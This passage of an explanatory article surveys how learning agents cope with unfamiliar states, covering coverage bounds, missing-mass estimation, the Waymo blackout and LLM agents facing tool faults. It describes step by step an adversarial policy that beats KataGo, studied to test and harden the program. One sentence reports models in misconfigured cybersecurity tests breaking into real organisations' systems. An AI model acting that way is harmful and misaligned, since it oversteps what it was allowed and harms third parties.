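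Returning to old states helps SAC a lot even though it already stores old experiences, probably because a stored experience shows only what an earlier policy did, whereas a restart lets the agent try its current policy from that state and see whether it falls. Restarting this way requires a simulator that can restore any saved state. On a real robot, someone would have to return the machine to an awkward mid-stride posture.

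Practicing from other agents' states also helped, but only when those states were varied enough. The failure rate was 13.2% with states from 16 other SAC agents and 55.7% with states from just one, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's runs.

### Racing drones

Similar habits appear in racing drones. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) examined policies each trained on a single track. They added a gate exactly on one drone's usual path, so it could have continued as before. The drone cleared the new gate, then became unstable and crashed. On an unfamiliar track, another policy turned the wrong way at the first gate, in the direction its training track had required.

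The extra gate changes both the environment and what the drone observes, so this isn't a pure test of off-path states. Still, it shows that a policy can depend on the exact sequence of observations in its usual run, even when the right manoeuvre hasn't changed.

Green and colleagues then trained one policy on many tracks in parallel and replaced each track when the drone stopped improving on it. This policy completed 69.8% of its attempts on unseen tracks, compared with 0.0% for single-track policies and 2.4% for the best earlier method. It was about 15% slower than policies trained for the track being flown. On a real drone, it completed all four test tracks on every attempt.

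As in Key2Door, the kind of variety mattered. Placing the training gates at random instead of along smooth, flyable curves halved the policy's combined score for success and speed. Replacing tracks at random times was slightly worse than never replacing them. The researchers have not yet established how the policy copes with moving gates, new obstacles or very different kinds of track.

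## Large state spaces and what testing leaves unseen

A tester can check an agent in the corridor by starting it in each of the 20 cells and counting the failures. A walking robot or a racing drone has too many states to test one by one, so researchers measure coverage by comparing how often a situation occurs in the training data with how often it occurs in use.

### The coverage coefficient

Suppose a target policy π spends a share d_π(s, a) of its time taking action a in state s, and this pair makes up a share μ(s, a) of the training data. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two over all pairs:

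C = max d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

If π spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100. If π uses a pair that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite. The corridor policy that returns from the side cells has an infinite ratio if the designer collects only runs without knocks, no matter how many.

The coefficient limits how much a learner's average error can grow when π is in control. Write err(s, a) for the error on one pair. Then

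Σ d_π · err = Σ (d_π / μ) · μ · err ≤ C · Σ μ · err.

If C = 100 and a learner's average error is 0.001 in the situations its data came from, its average error under π is at most 0.1. The bound is this high because all of the error might fall on the worst-covered pair.

A learner doesn't know in advance which policy will be best, so Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, take the largest ratio over every policy it might choose and every time step. This version of the coefficient matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of records. Fitted Q-iteration, a common offline method, repeatedly fits a function that predicts future reward. The number of examples it needs to come within ε of the best possible reward has a bound that is polynomial in the coefficient, the run length, 1/ε and the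 logarithm of the number of candidate functions, and that does not include the number of states. The guarantee requires a demanding assumption, that the candidate functions include the exact result of every update.

Xie and colleagues then considered agents that gather their own data. They call the lowest coefficient that any data distribution could achieve in an environment its coverability. They proved that it equals a sum over all state-action pairs, in which each pair contributes the highest probability with which any policy can reach it at a given step. (If the sum differs between steps, the largest one counts.)

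Suppose an agent's first action selects one of 1,000 rooms, each with a single possible action. For each room, some policy reaches it with probability 1, so the coverability is 1,000, and the best dataset would draw 0.1% of its samples from each room. If a lottery assigns the room instead, the agent enters each one with probability 0.001 whatever it does, and the coverability is 1. By this measure, having many states makes learning harder only to the extent that the agent's choices determine which ones it visits.

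Their main result concerns an existing algorithm, GOLF, which keeps every candidate function that fits the data so far and acts on the one with the highest predicted reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, its total shortfall over T episodes of H steps is at most proportional to H√(C_cov · T · log|F|), where C_cov is the coverability and |F| is the number of candidates. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. GOLF does not need to be given the data distribution that has the low coefficient. Adding irrelevant detail to the observations, such as clouds drifting in the background, does not increase the coverability.

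Some offline methods need data only on the states the best policy visits. Xie and colleagues also proved that the existence of such data does not make online learning efficient. Every environment has such data, because the best policy's own runs would suffice, but the agent still has to find them.

All these guarantees concern average reward. If the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always fails in a situation that arises in one in a million episodes loses at most 0.000001 per episode on average, so it can satisfy almost any practical bound without learning what to do in that situation.

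### Rare situations

An agent will probably never see such a situation in 100,000 training episodes. The chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. Raising this to 95% takes three million episodes. A single appearance may also teach the agent very little, and an average of 100 appearances takes 100 million episodes. But if a thousand copies of the agent each run a thousand episodes a day after release, the situation will come up about once a day.

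Situations that are individually rare can also be common as a group. Suppose there are 100,000 such situations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any episode, and no episode contains more than one. Together they occur in 10% of episodes. After 100,000 training episodes, the agent has still not seen about 90% of them on average, so the next episode has about a 9% chance of containing one that is new to it.

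The same arithmetic limits testing. If an agent completes 100,000 independent test episodes without failing, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000 episodes. That bound is 30 times the rate of the single rare situation, which occurs in about 1 in a million episodes.

### Estimating the share of unseen situations

In practice, nobody has a list of the rare situations or their probabilities. Statisticians can still estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared. The problem goes back to Alan Turing's and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate is

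(number of situations seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

If 300 situations each occurred exactly once in 10,000 observations, the next observation has a probability of about 300/10,000 = 3% of being new.

This works because any of the 10,000 observations could have come last. An observation in that position would have been new if its situation occurred nowhere else in the sample, which is true of exactly 300 observations.

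*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the estimate is at most about 0.618/n for n observations, whatever the distribution. With 10,000 observations, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points, which is small compared with an estimate of 3% but large compared with a risk of one in a million. If every situation in the sample occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though unseen situations may well remain. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator reliably keeps its error small relative to the true value, even as the sample grows.

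The estimate also assumes independent observations from a single distribution. Successive states in a run are not independent, because a robot in the kitchen now will probably be in the kitchen a second later. A tester could avoid this by taking one state from each of many separate runs, but the result would still apply only to the policy and environment that produced those runs. Retraining the agent or moving it to another building changes which states it visits.

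Above all, the tester needs a rule for when two situations count as the same. If they must match in every pixel of a camera image, almost every observation is new and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only categories are "indoors" and "outdoors", the estimate soon falls to zero. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate to cases where an observation counts as seen if it lies within a distance r of an earlier one. But the tester still has to choose r and a way of measuring distance. If distance is measured by comparing pixels, an image of a child on a road may count as seen because it differs in only a few pixels from an earlier image of the same road without the child.

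A suitable rule for judging a policy would group states that the agent handles equally well, but the tester doesn't yet know which states those are. The missing mass is also not a failure rate, because an agent may act well in a new situation and badly in a familiar one.

### An opponent that chooses the states

Averages over ordinary runs are a poor guide when an opponent can choose where the agent ends up. KataGo is an open-source program for Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. It learned by playing against itself and, with enough search, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it:

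1. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but did not use its internal weights.
3. It begins against an early version of KataGo. As its win rate rises, it faces later versions and then versions that search more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the training against the patched program and got an adversary that leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training this second adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train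 KataGo.

The table shows how often the second adversary beat KataGo without the patch. A visit is one pass through the tree of possible continuations. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

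The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. In most of the games KataGo lost to it, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo replans at every move and uses the exact rules of the game, so neither an outdated plan nor a wrong model of the game explains these losses. However, it searches only a limited number of moves ahead and relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network evaluates rings incorrectly. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, presumably because more of the continuations it searches include the capture.

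KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won very few games, but after further training against the new networks it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks trained this way and two other defences. The first alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines local patterns to represent the whole board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

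| Defence | KataGo's search per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All four adversaries used rings. The transformer's losses show that the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may give a program little reason to explore unusual positions.

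The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against one fixed attack took little computation, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computation.

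The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Humans hardly notice these differences and can defend against every version in much the same way, but practice with one version did not reliably prepare KataGo for the next. A tester who grouped situations as humans do would therefore have greatly overestimated KataGo's coverage.

### Searching for avoidable failures

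Researchers found KataGo's weakness by using a program to search for it. Testers can also search for states where an agent fails in tasks without an opponent, but they then have to separate failures caused by the agent's mistakes from failures in dead ends, where no policy could succeed.

In *Debugging a Policy* (2022), Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues define a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better. Like competence based on future reward, this definition depends on the whole run that follows, so every corridor cell is a bug for the agent that never learned to leave the side cells. A policy can have bugs even when each of its actions could be part of a successful run, for example if it walks back and forth forever between two cells that each have a door to the goal.

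Their program searches in three steps:

1. It takes short random walks of up to five actions from the task's start state or from a test state it has already found. It prefers actions after which the policy needs a long time to reach the goal, and it keeps only states with some new combination of features.
2. It runs the policy from each test state.
3. It applies a test oracle, a procedure that tries to prove that the policy could have done better.

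The third step is difficult because finding the best possible result means solving the planning problem, and a designer who could do that easily would have little need for a learned policy. The oracles therefore confirm some bugs and miss others. If every action can be undone, a plan always exists because the agent can return to the start, so every failure is a bug. Another oracle tries all sequences of up to two actions and runs the policy from each resulting state. If the policy fails from the test state but succeeds from one of these states, the test state is a bug.

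Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural policies on standard planning problems, using only tasks that the policy could already solve from the usual starting state. The table shows the share of test states from which the policy failed although a solution existed. The researchers used perfect oracles for these figures, which was possible because they could build such oracles for these domains.

| Domain | Tasks solved from the usual start | Avoidable failures, random walks | Avoidable failures, walks biased towards poor performance |
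|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 8.5% | 64.4% |
| Satellite | 16 of 20 | 16.9% | 85.7% |
| Scanalyzer | 50 of 50 | 4.0% | 28.5% |
| Gripper | 35 of 35 | 0% | 0% |
| Spanner | 40 of 40 | 0% | 0% |

The Scanalyzer policy had a perfect score on the ordinary tasks but failed from many states a few random walks away. In Spanner, the policy reached the goal from an average of 3 of about 143 test states per task, but it had no bugs because all the others were dead ends, from which the goal can't be reached. A test that counted every failure would have made it look like the worst policy in the table. In Gripper, the policy always reached the goal, but its route was suboptimal from about 90% of the test states.

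The search favours states where the policy does badly, so the percentages do not measure how often the policy would fail in use. The search also takes hours to produce a meaningful result with these policies.

Later oracles are faster, and some compare related states instead of searching for a plan. *Gimitest* (2026) applies this idea to Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. If the agent succeeds from one start but fails when the pole starts closer to upright, the failure reveals a bug. The test found over 100 such cases in one policy. For planning problems, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) found that oracles of this type detected bugs much more quickly than search did, and that combining the two almost always worked best.

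*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to actions with several possible outcomes. A state is a bug if the policy might cause an accident from there that another policy would be certain to avoid. If a car accelerates into a wall, it was already in a bug state when it turned a corner 27 steps earlier, because the run from there ends in an avoidable crash. The decision responsible, called a fault, is the action that took the car from a state where it could still guarantee safety to one where it couldn't. The program finds faults by working backwards from the accident.

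It can also check whether changing a single decision in each run would make the policy safe. In the experiments, proving that a safe alternative existed was often very fast, unlike proving that a policy's route was suboptimal. Proving a fault was harder because it requires showing that no safe policy remains.

Researchers have begun to use these tests during training. *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to choose between policies, and *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies them in reinforcement learning. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) introduces the newest oracles, which look for bugs by comparing policies. This suits the definition of a bug well, since one better policy is enough to prove that a bug exists.

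*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the original method works only where the tester has an exact description of a deterministic environment. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) describes a planner that needs only a simulator, because it checks whether a task is solvable by trying sequences of actions and observing where they lead.

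Testing programs can contain errors. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found severe bugs in the original code of MDPFuzz, a well-known tool for testing policies, and found that the code differed significantly from the published algorithm. Even a correct program can search only the states that its model or simulator can represent. If a simulated kitchen has no glass doors, for example, the search will never put the robot in front of one.

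## States missing from the agent's description of the world

A robot's description of the world can leave things out, as the simulated kitchen left out glass doors. The robot can then act well in every state it can describe and still fail in a real building. Two states may look identical to it but need different actions, or its model may lack an important variable.

### States that look the same

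Suppose a delivery robot leaves a hospital lift on one of two floors with identical hallways. The ward is to the left on the first floor and to the right on the second. The camera image is the same on both floors, so any fixed rule based only on the current image sends the robot the wrong way on one of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve this. If the robot turns left with probability p, it chooses correctly with probability p on the first floor and 1 − p on the second, so on at least one floor it is correct no more than half the time.

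Memory can help even when practice can't, as with the corridor agent that sees only its distance from the start. A robot that keeps a record of the lift's movements can work out which floor it is on. Without that record, it could try turning left, provided the detour would do no harm. If it found a blank wall where the ward should be, it could infer which floor it was on and go right.

A designer who knows about the two floors can include both in the model. The planner then works with the probability of being on each floor instead of a single known state.

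### Variables missing from the model

Suppose the designer of a warehouse robot models its position, speed and load, but not whether the floor is wet. The robot always stops where it should on a dry floor, but slides past its mark half the time on a wet one. A planner that uses this model never allows for sliding, and neither does a policy trained in a simulator built from it. Checking every state in the model would not reveal the problem. The water may be visible to the robot's camera, but nothing in the model connects it with braking.

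Data from the real warehouse helps only partly. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in fifty, and the robot slides in half of its stops on wet days and never on dry days. Long-run records then show a slide in 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of stops. A model that applies this 1% chance to every stop is correct on average, but for a robot that makes 20 stops a day, it predicts five or more slides in one day about once in 2,000 years. This actually happens on almost every wet day. A worker who has to push the robot back after each slide would have little to do on average, but would have to do it about ten times on a wet day.

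A description can also include the right variable with the wrong value. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that models in misconfigured tests had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access, O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

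### The qualification problem

Designers can add a variable whenever they notice that one is missing, but they can't complete the list even for an ordinary action. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule for using the boat almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another condition. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem.

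His proposal was to say that the boat can cross unless something prevents it. In his version for stacking blocks, x will be on y after the action move(x, y) in situation s if there is no z for which

prevents(z, move(x, y), s)

holds. Separate rules give the known obstacles, such as another block on top of x. Circumscription then adds the assumption that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If no known fact implies a leak or a lack of oars, the program concludes that the boat is usable. If it later learns of a leak, it withdraws this conclusion. Ordinary logic does not allow that, because whatever follows from a set of facts also follows from any larger set.

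This assumption lets a program act without a complete list, but it may be false. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the same paper, McCarthy imagines giving someone the puzzle of getting six people across a river in a boat for two. The person suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream, then a helicopter. After hearing the intended solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. By convention, a puzzle contains only what its text and common sense imply, but at a real river that assumption is only a hypothesis. McCarthy notes that a program could carry out its plan at once or first look for facts that might change it.

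McCarthy did not think probabilities would remove the difficulty. People usually don't include a sea monster among the possible outcomes, so they never give it a probability. A designer could add a catch-all outcome, "something else goes wrong", and estimate how often it occurs. This would help in deciding how much spare time to allow for a crossing, but it would not determine what the agent should do, since a leak and a missing oar call for different responses.

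A learned policy may depend on anything that stayed the same throughout its training, even though it has no list of conditions. If every boat in training had oars, the policy's success with those boats is not evidence of how it would act in a boat without oars.

### Stopping or carrying on

A program that checks a plan's conditions typically fails differently from a neural network that has learned a policy. Suppose a plan requires oars, and someone has replaced them with a paddle. The program finds the condition false, looks for another plan and stops if there is none. The network still returns an action. It may use the paddle sensibly, because paddles resemble oars, or it may make useless rowing movements. If the boat has a leak, and neither the plan's conditions nor the network's training included leaks, both may set off.

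Stopping is not always the safer way to fail. A robot crossing a river loses time if it stops on the bank, but it drifts with the current if it stops rowing in midstream.

### What the agent can do about an unfamiliar state

A designer can add a novelty detector, which compares observations with the training data or the results of actions with predictions. It might detect the wet floor from the camera image, or at the latest when the robot first slides. It doesn't help in the hospital, where both hallways look familiar. It may also raise many false alarms. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector correctly classifies 99% of familiar moments and 99% of unfamiliar ones. In a million moments, it raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so a robot that stops at every alarm will get very little work done.

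The agent can also gather information before it acts. Suppose the hospital robot can read a floor sign in 10 seconds, and a wrong turn wastes 60. If both floors are equally likely, guessing wastes 30 seconds on average, so the robot should read the sign. If 95% of deliveries are to the first floor, always turning left wastes only 3 seconds on average, so the robot should skip the sign. The robot can't do this calculation for a variable missing from its model, because it needs a list of the possibilities and their probabilities.

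A safe default, such as stopping or returning to base, doesn't require the agent to know what is wrong. But whether stopping is safe depends on the surroundings, which the agent may have misjudged. For example, a robot that stops in a fire exit endangers people by blocking their way out, even if stopping protects the robot.

Asking a person brings in knowledge that the model lacks, but it takes time and staff, and it works badly when many agents need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles asks for help about once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. This keeps about eight people busy, so a staff of 15, who can give 1,800 answers an hour, can manage easily. If something then makes every vehicle need a new answer after every ten minutes of driving, 1,800 answers allow 300 hours of driving in each hour, enough to keep 300 vehicles moving. The other 700 are waiting at any given moment,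 and the average wait is 23 minutes per request.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis relied on both a safe default and human help. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and cars stopped in the middle of rides.

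Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its self-driving cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a remote worker for confirmation before they proceed. The cars already had this rule when a power outage hit, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also produced a surge of confirmation requests, and some answers came late.

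Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above their usual number, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops in the regulator's category for cars that can't proceed for two minutes or more without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

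These figures understate the harm, because one car in the wrong place can do a lot of damage. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported on a city hearing in March 2026. At least three cars had directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters were unable to get past on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the outage. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. (SFCTA also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.)

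The outage resembles the example of the identical hallways because a dark traffic light looks the same to the car whether one light is broken or the whole area has lost power. Asking for confirmation is reasonable at a single broken light, where the answer usually comes promptly, but in a blackout the request may leave the car standing in the junction. Waymo's remedy fits this interpretation, since the company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

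Many cars also needed help at once, as with the slides on the wet floor. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. At the hearing, it declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the service could have handled. Stanford CIS, a research centre for law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

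In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in case of catastrophic failure. Spare staff would shorten the wait but have little to do on ordinary days. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that operators can handle an earthquake. Marking a blackout on the map would solve only part of that problem, because an earthquake may also crack roads and bring down buildings.

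Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake of carrying on when they should have stopped. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 of them after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). In November, after several cars had stalled in heavy rain, Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service before further storms arrived. Suspending service doesn't depend on any car recognising a flood, but it leaves passengers without a service and only works when someone foresees the danger.

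### Language-model agents in a changing grid

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested language models in a game with hidden information, changing conditions and noise. The agent has to collect three key fragments on a square grid and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, and some cells in that area may be shown incorrectly.

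The instructions don't explain how certain "rule tiles" work. If the agent activates one while it has plenty of energy, a key fragment appears half the time. If it has little energy and the tile is next to a hazard, the tile becomes a hazard too. Other cells stay undetermined until the agent spends energy to measure them. It can also spend energy to see further for one step.

Conditions shift every 25 steps, which can make actions less reliable or use more energy. Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to a fixed landing tile. After 100 steps, the agent's abilities change, so its moves may fail more often or its sensors may use more energy. Hazards can spread throughout the game.

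Each of the five models played 50 random games on each grid size, with all these features active. The table shows the percentage they won.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With 50 games per entry, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so many of the differences between the first four models could be due to chance. Even a perfect player might not win every game. The default map has two key fragments and two rule tiles. If no undetermined cell contains another fragment, an agent that activates both tiles with plenty of energy obtains the third fragment with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

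Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that there is a large gap between solving a task under ideal conditions and coping with realistic ones. The main results can't show how large it is because they include no games without the disturbances. Further tests varied one disturbance at a time, sometimes with surprising results. GPT-5.2, for example, won nearly every game when the game moved it every ten steps. But each setting had only five games, so one game changed the win rate by 20 percentage points.

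The models differed clearly in how they gathered information. The GPT and Gemini models mostly scanned and measured at the start, then moved around. GPT-5 mini did this the most and took the fewest steps in the games it won, averaging 41.7 on the largest grid, compared with 85.2 for GPT-5.2. Some of this difference may come from the maps, since each average includes only the games that model won. Qwen3 hardly scanned or measured, used up most of its energy early by activating things, and won one of 150 games.

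These agents had more warning than the robot on the wet floor. The prompt included a notice that the world might change and that their observations might be wrong. They also had a log of failed moves and changes in the environment. By contrast, an agent whose software tool fails silently has to discover the problem itself.

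## Language-model agents when tools fail or conditions change

A language-model agent is a language model together with a program that runs it in a loop. At each step, the program gives the model a text containing the user's instruction, a description of the available tools, and everything the agent has done and observed so far. The model continues the text with its next action, such as a web search or a request to an airline's booking service. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again.

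### Histories in place of states

After t steps, the agent's history is h = (instruction, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that followed it. The agent's policy π(a | h) is the probability the model gives each possible next action based on this history. The agent can respond to any history that fits into the model's input, because a language model can continue any text, even one that ends with an unforeseen error message.

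With 270 tools, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ possible sequences of ten calls, without counting the arguments and results, so nobody can check the agent's response to each one. The model has to generalise from its training, which includes a lot of text about software errors. It may therefore respond sensibly to a "404" error the first time it receives one as an agent.

An agent's history can help it distinguish situations that currently look the same, like the two hospital hallways. But a change in the history can also make the agent act differently in the same situation. If an agent has booked a flight and should now book a hotel, but the flight booking drops out of its history, it may book the flight again even though the airline still has the first booking. The history also contains only what the tools reported. If the booking service reports success without making a booking, the agent has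 no reason to try again unless it checks.

### Planning first, step by step or with revisions

In ReAct, one of the most common designs, the model writes some reasoning and one action, sees the result, and repeats until it finishes. A plan-then-execute agent writes a complete list of steps before acting. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and similar devices, calls a plan global if the agent makes it once and never adjusts it to events. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), the part of the agent that carries out the list may be a simple loop that calls one function per step, or a more flexible ReAct agent that works out how to complete each item. Planning first can save time and money, because ReAct runs the model once for every action.

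*As Expected?* (2026) describes a robot that has to put a pear on a sofa but fails to pick the pear up. An agent that carries out a batch of planned actions still drives to the sofa and tries to put down a pear it isn't holding. The paper proposes writing down what the robot should see after an action, then stopping to replan if the camera image contradicts it, much as PLANEX checked the conditions of Shakey's plans. For three actions, this method uses one model call and 968 weighted tokens (pieces of text), compared with three calls and 2,476 weighted tokens for ReAct. Replanning would use additional tokens.

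*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) proves that an agent that chooses its actions step by step can, in principle, succeed at least as often as the same model planning in advance. For instance, the agent could write the whole plan at the first step and then issue the actions one at a time.

A small pilot in *VReAct* (2026) compares versions of one agent with and without a planner. The version without a planner averaged 11.8 steps and 19,511 prompt tokens per run, compared with 14.2 steps and 17,226 prompt tokens with a planner. Across all versions, one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. The runs with a plan also took 43% more steps. The researchers sorted the runs into these two groups afterwards, and the versions differed in other ways, so planning may not explain the whole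 gap. The plans were probably also poor, since a second model rejected all five when its approval was required before they could be carried out.

A revising agent starts with a plan but replaces it when necessary. When progress stalls or the plan becomes infeasible, the agent in *PreFlect* (2026) works out why and then makes a new plan. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that its revising agent uses 20–30% more tokens per step than ReAct but needs 30–40% fewer steps on complex tasks. That comes to 9–28% fewer tokens per task. The PilotRL model was trained specifically to work with such plans, so an ordinary model might save less.

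A revised plan can work better even when it matches human plans less closely. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web agents made new plans after exploring the sites. For plans in ordinary language, perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed considerably more of their subgoals.

An agent can also learn when to plan. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model that makes this decision itself achieved an average reward of 0.387 using 1,714 tokens, compared with 0.343 using 1,870 tokens before the reinforcement-learning stage of its training. A 70-billion-parameter model without such training reached 0.379 at best.

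Success rates from separate papers are a poor basis for choosing between designs because the papers often use different underlying models. AdaPlanner, an agent that revises its plans, completed 91.8% of a set of household tasks with GPT-3 but 80.6% with GPT-3.5, according to figures collected in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026).

### Tools that fail with and without an error message

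Agents depend on tools that they don't control. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies records of agent failures by their source. It attributes a failure to the agent if the agent invented an incorrect argument for a tool, and to an external cause if the request was valid but the service was down. Of 1,196 records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems, 315 concerned a failed external tool or service. The researchers warn that such counts don't show how often each type of failure occurs.

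Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a test called ToolMaze, which makes a chosen tool fail during a task. Its 270 simulated tools do things like check a share price, convert currency or book a flight. There are 100 tasks at each of four levels of complexity:

1. A chain of five to seven steps, with no alternatives.
2. A chain with at least one tool that another tool, or a few tools together, can replace.
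3. A chain where one series of tools can replace another series.
4. A longer task, averaging 11 steps, with several such alternatives.

The agents attempted each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault, which were either explicit or implicit and either transient or permanent. An explicit fault returns an error message. An implicit fault returns a well-formed but wrong answer, such as the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, or a confirmed booking with no booking number. Transient faults affect only the first call, while permanent faults continue. The fault affects whichever of the interchangeable tools the agent uses first, so an agent can't avoid it by happening to choose another one. If a permanent fault leaves no way to finish the task, the agent should stop and report the problem.

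The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the nine models. The second number in a cell is the rate when the prompt included a warning that tools might fail, an instruction to check whether results made sense, and a rule for when to stop.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
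| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 22.8 → 25.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 7.3 → 9.0 |

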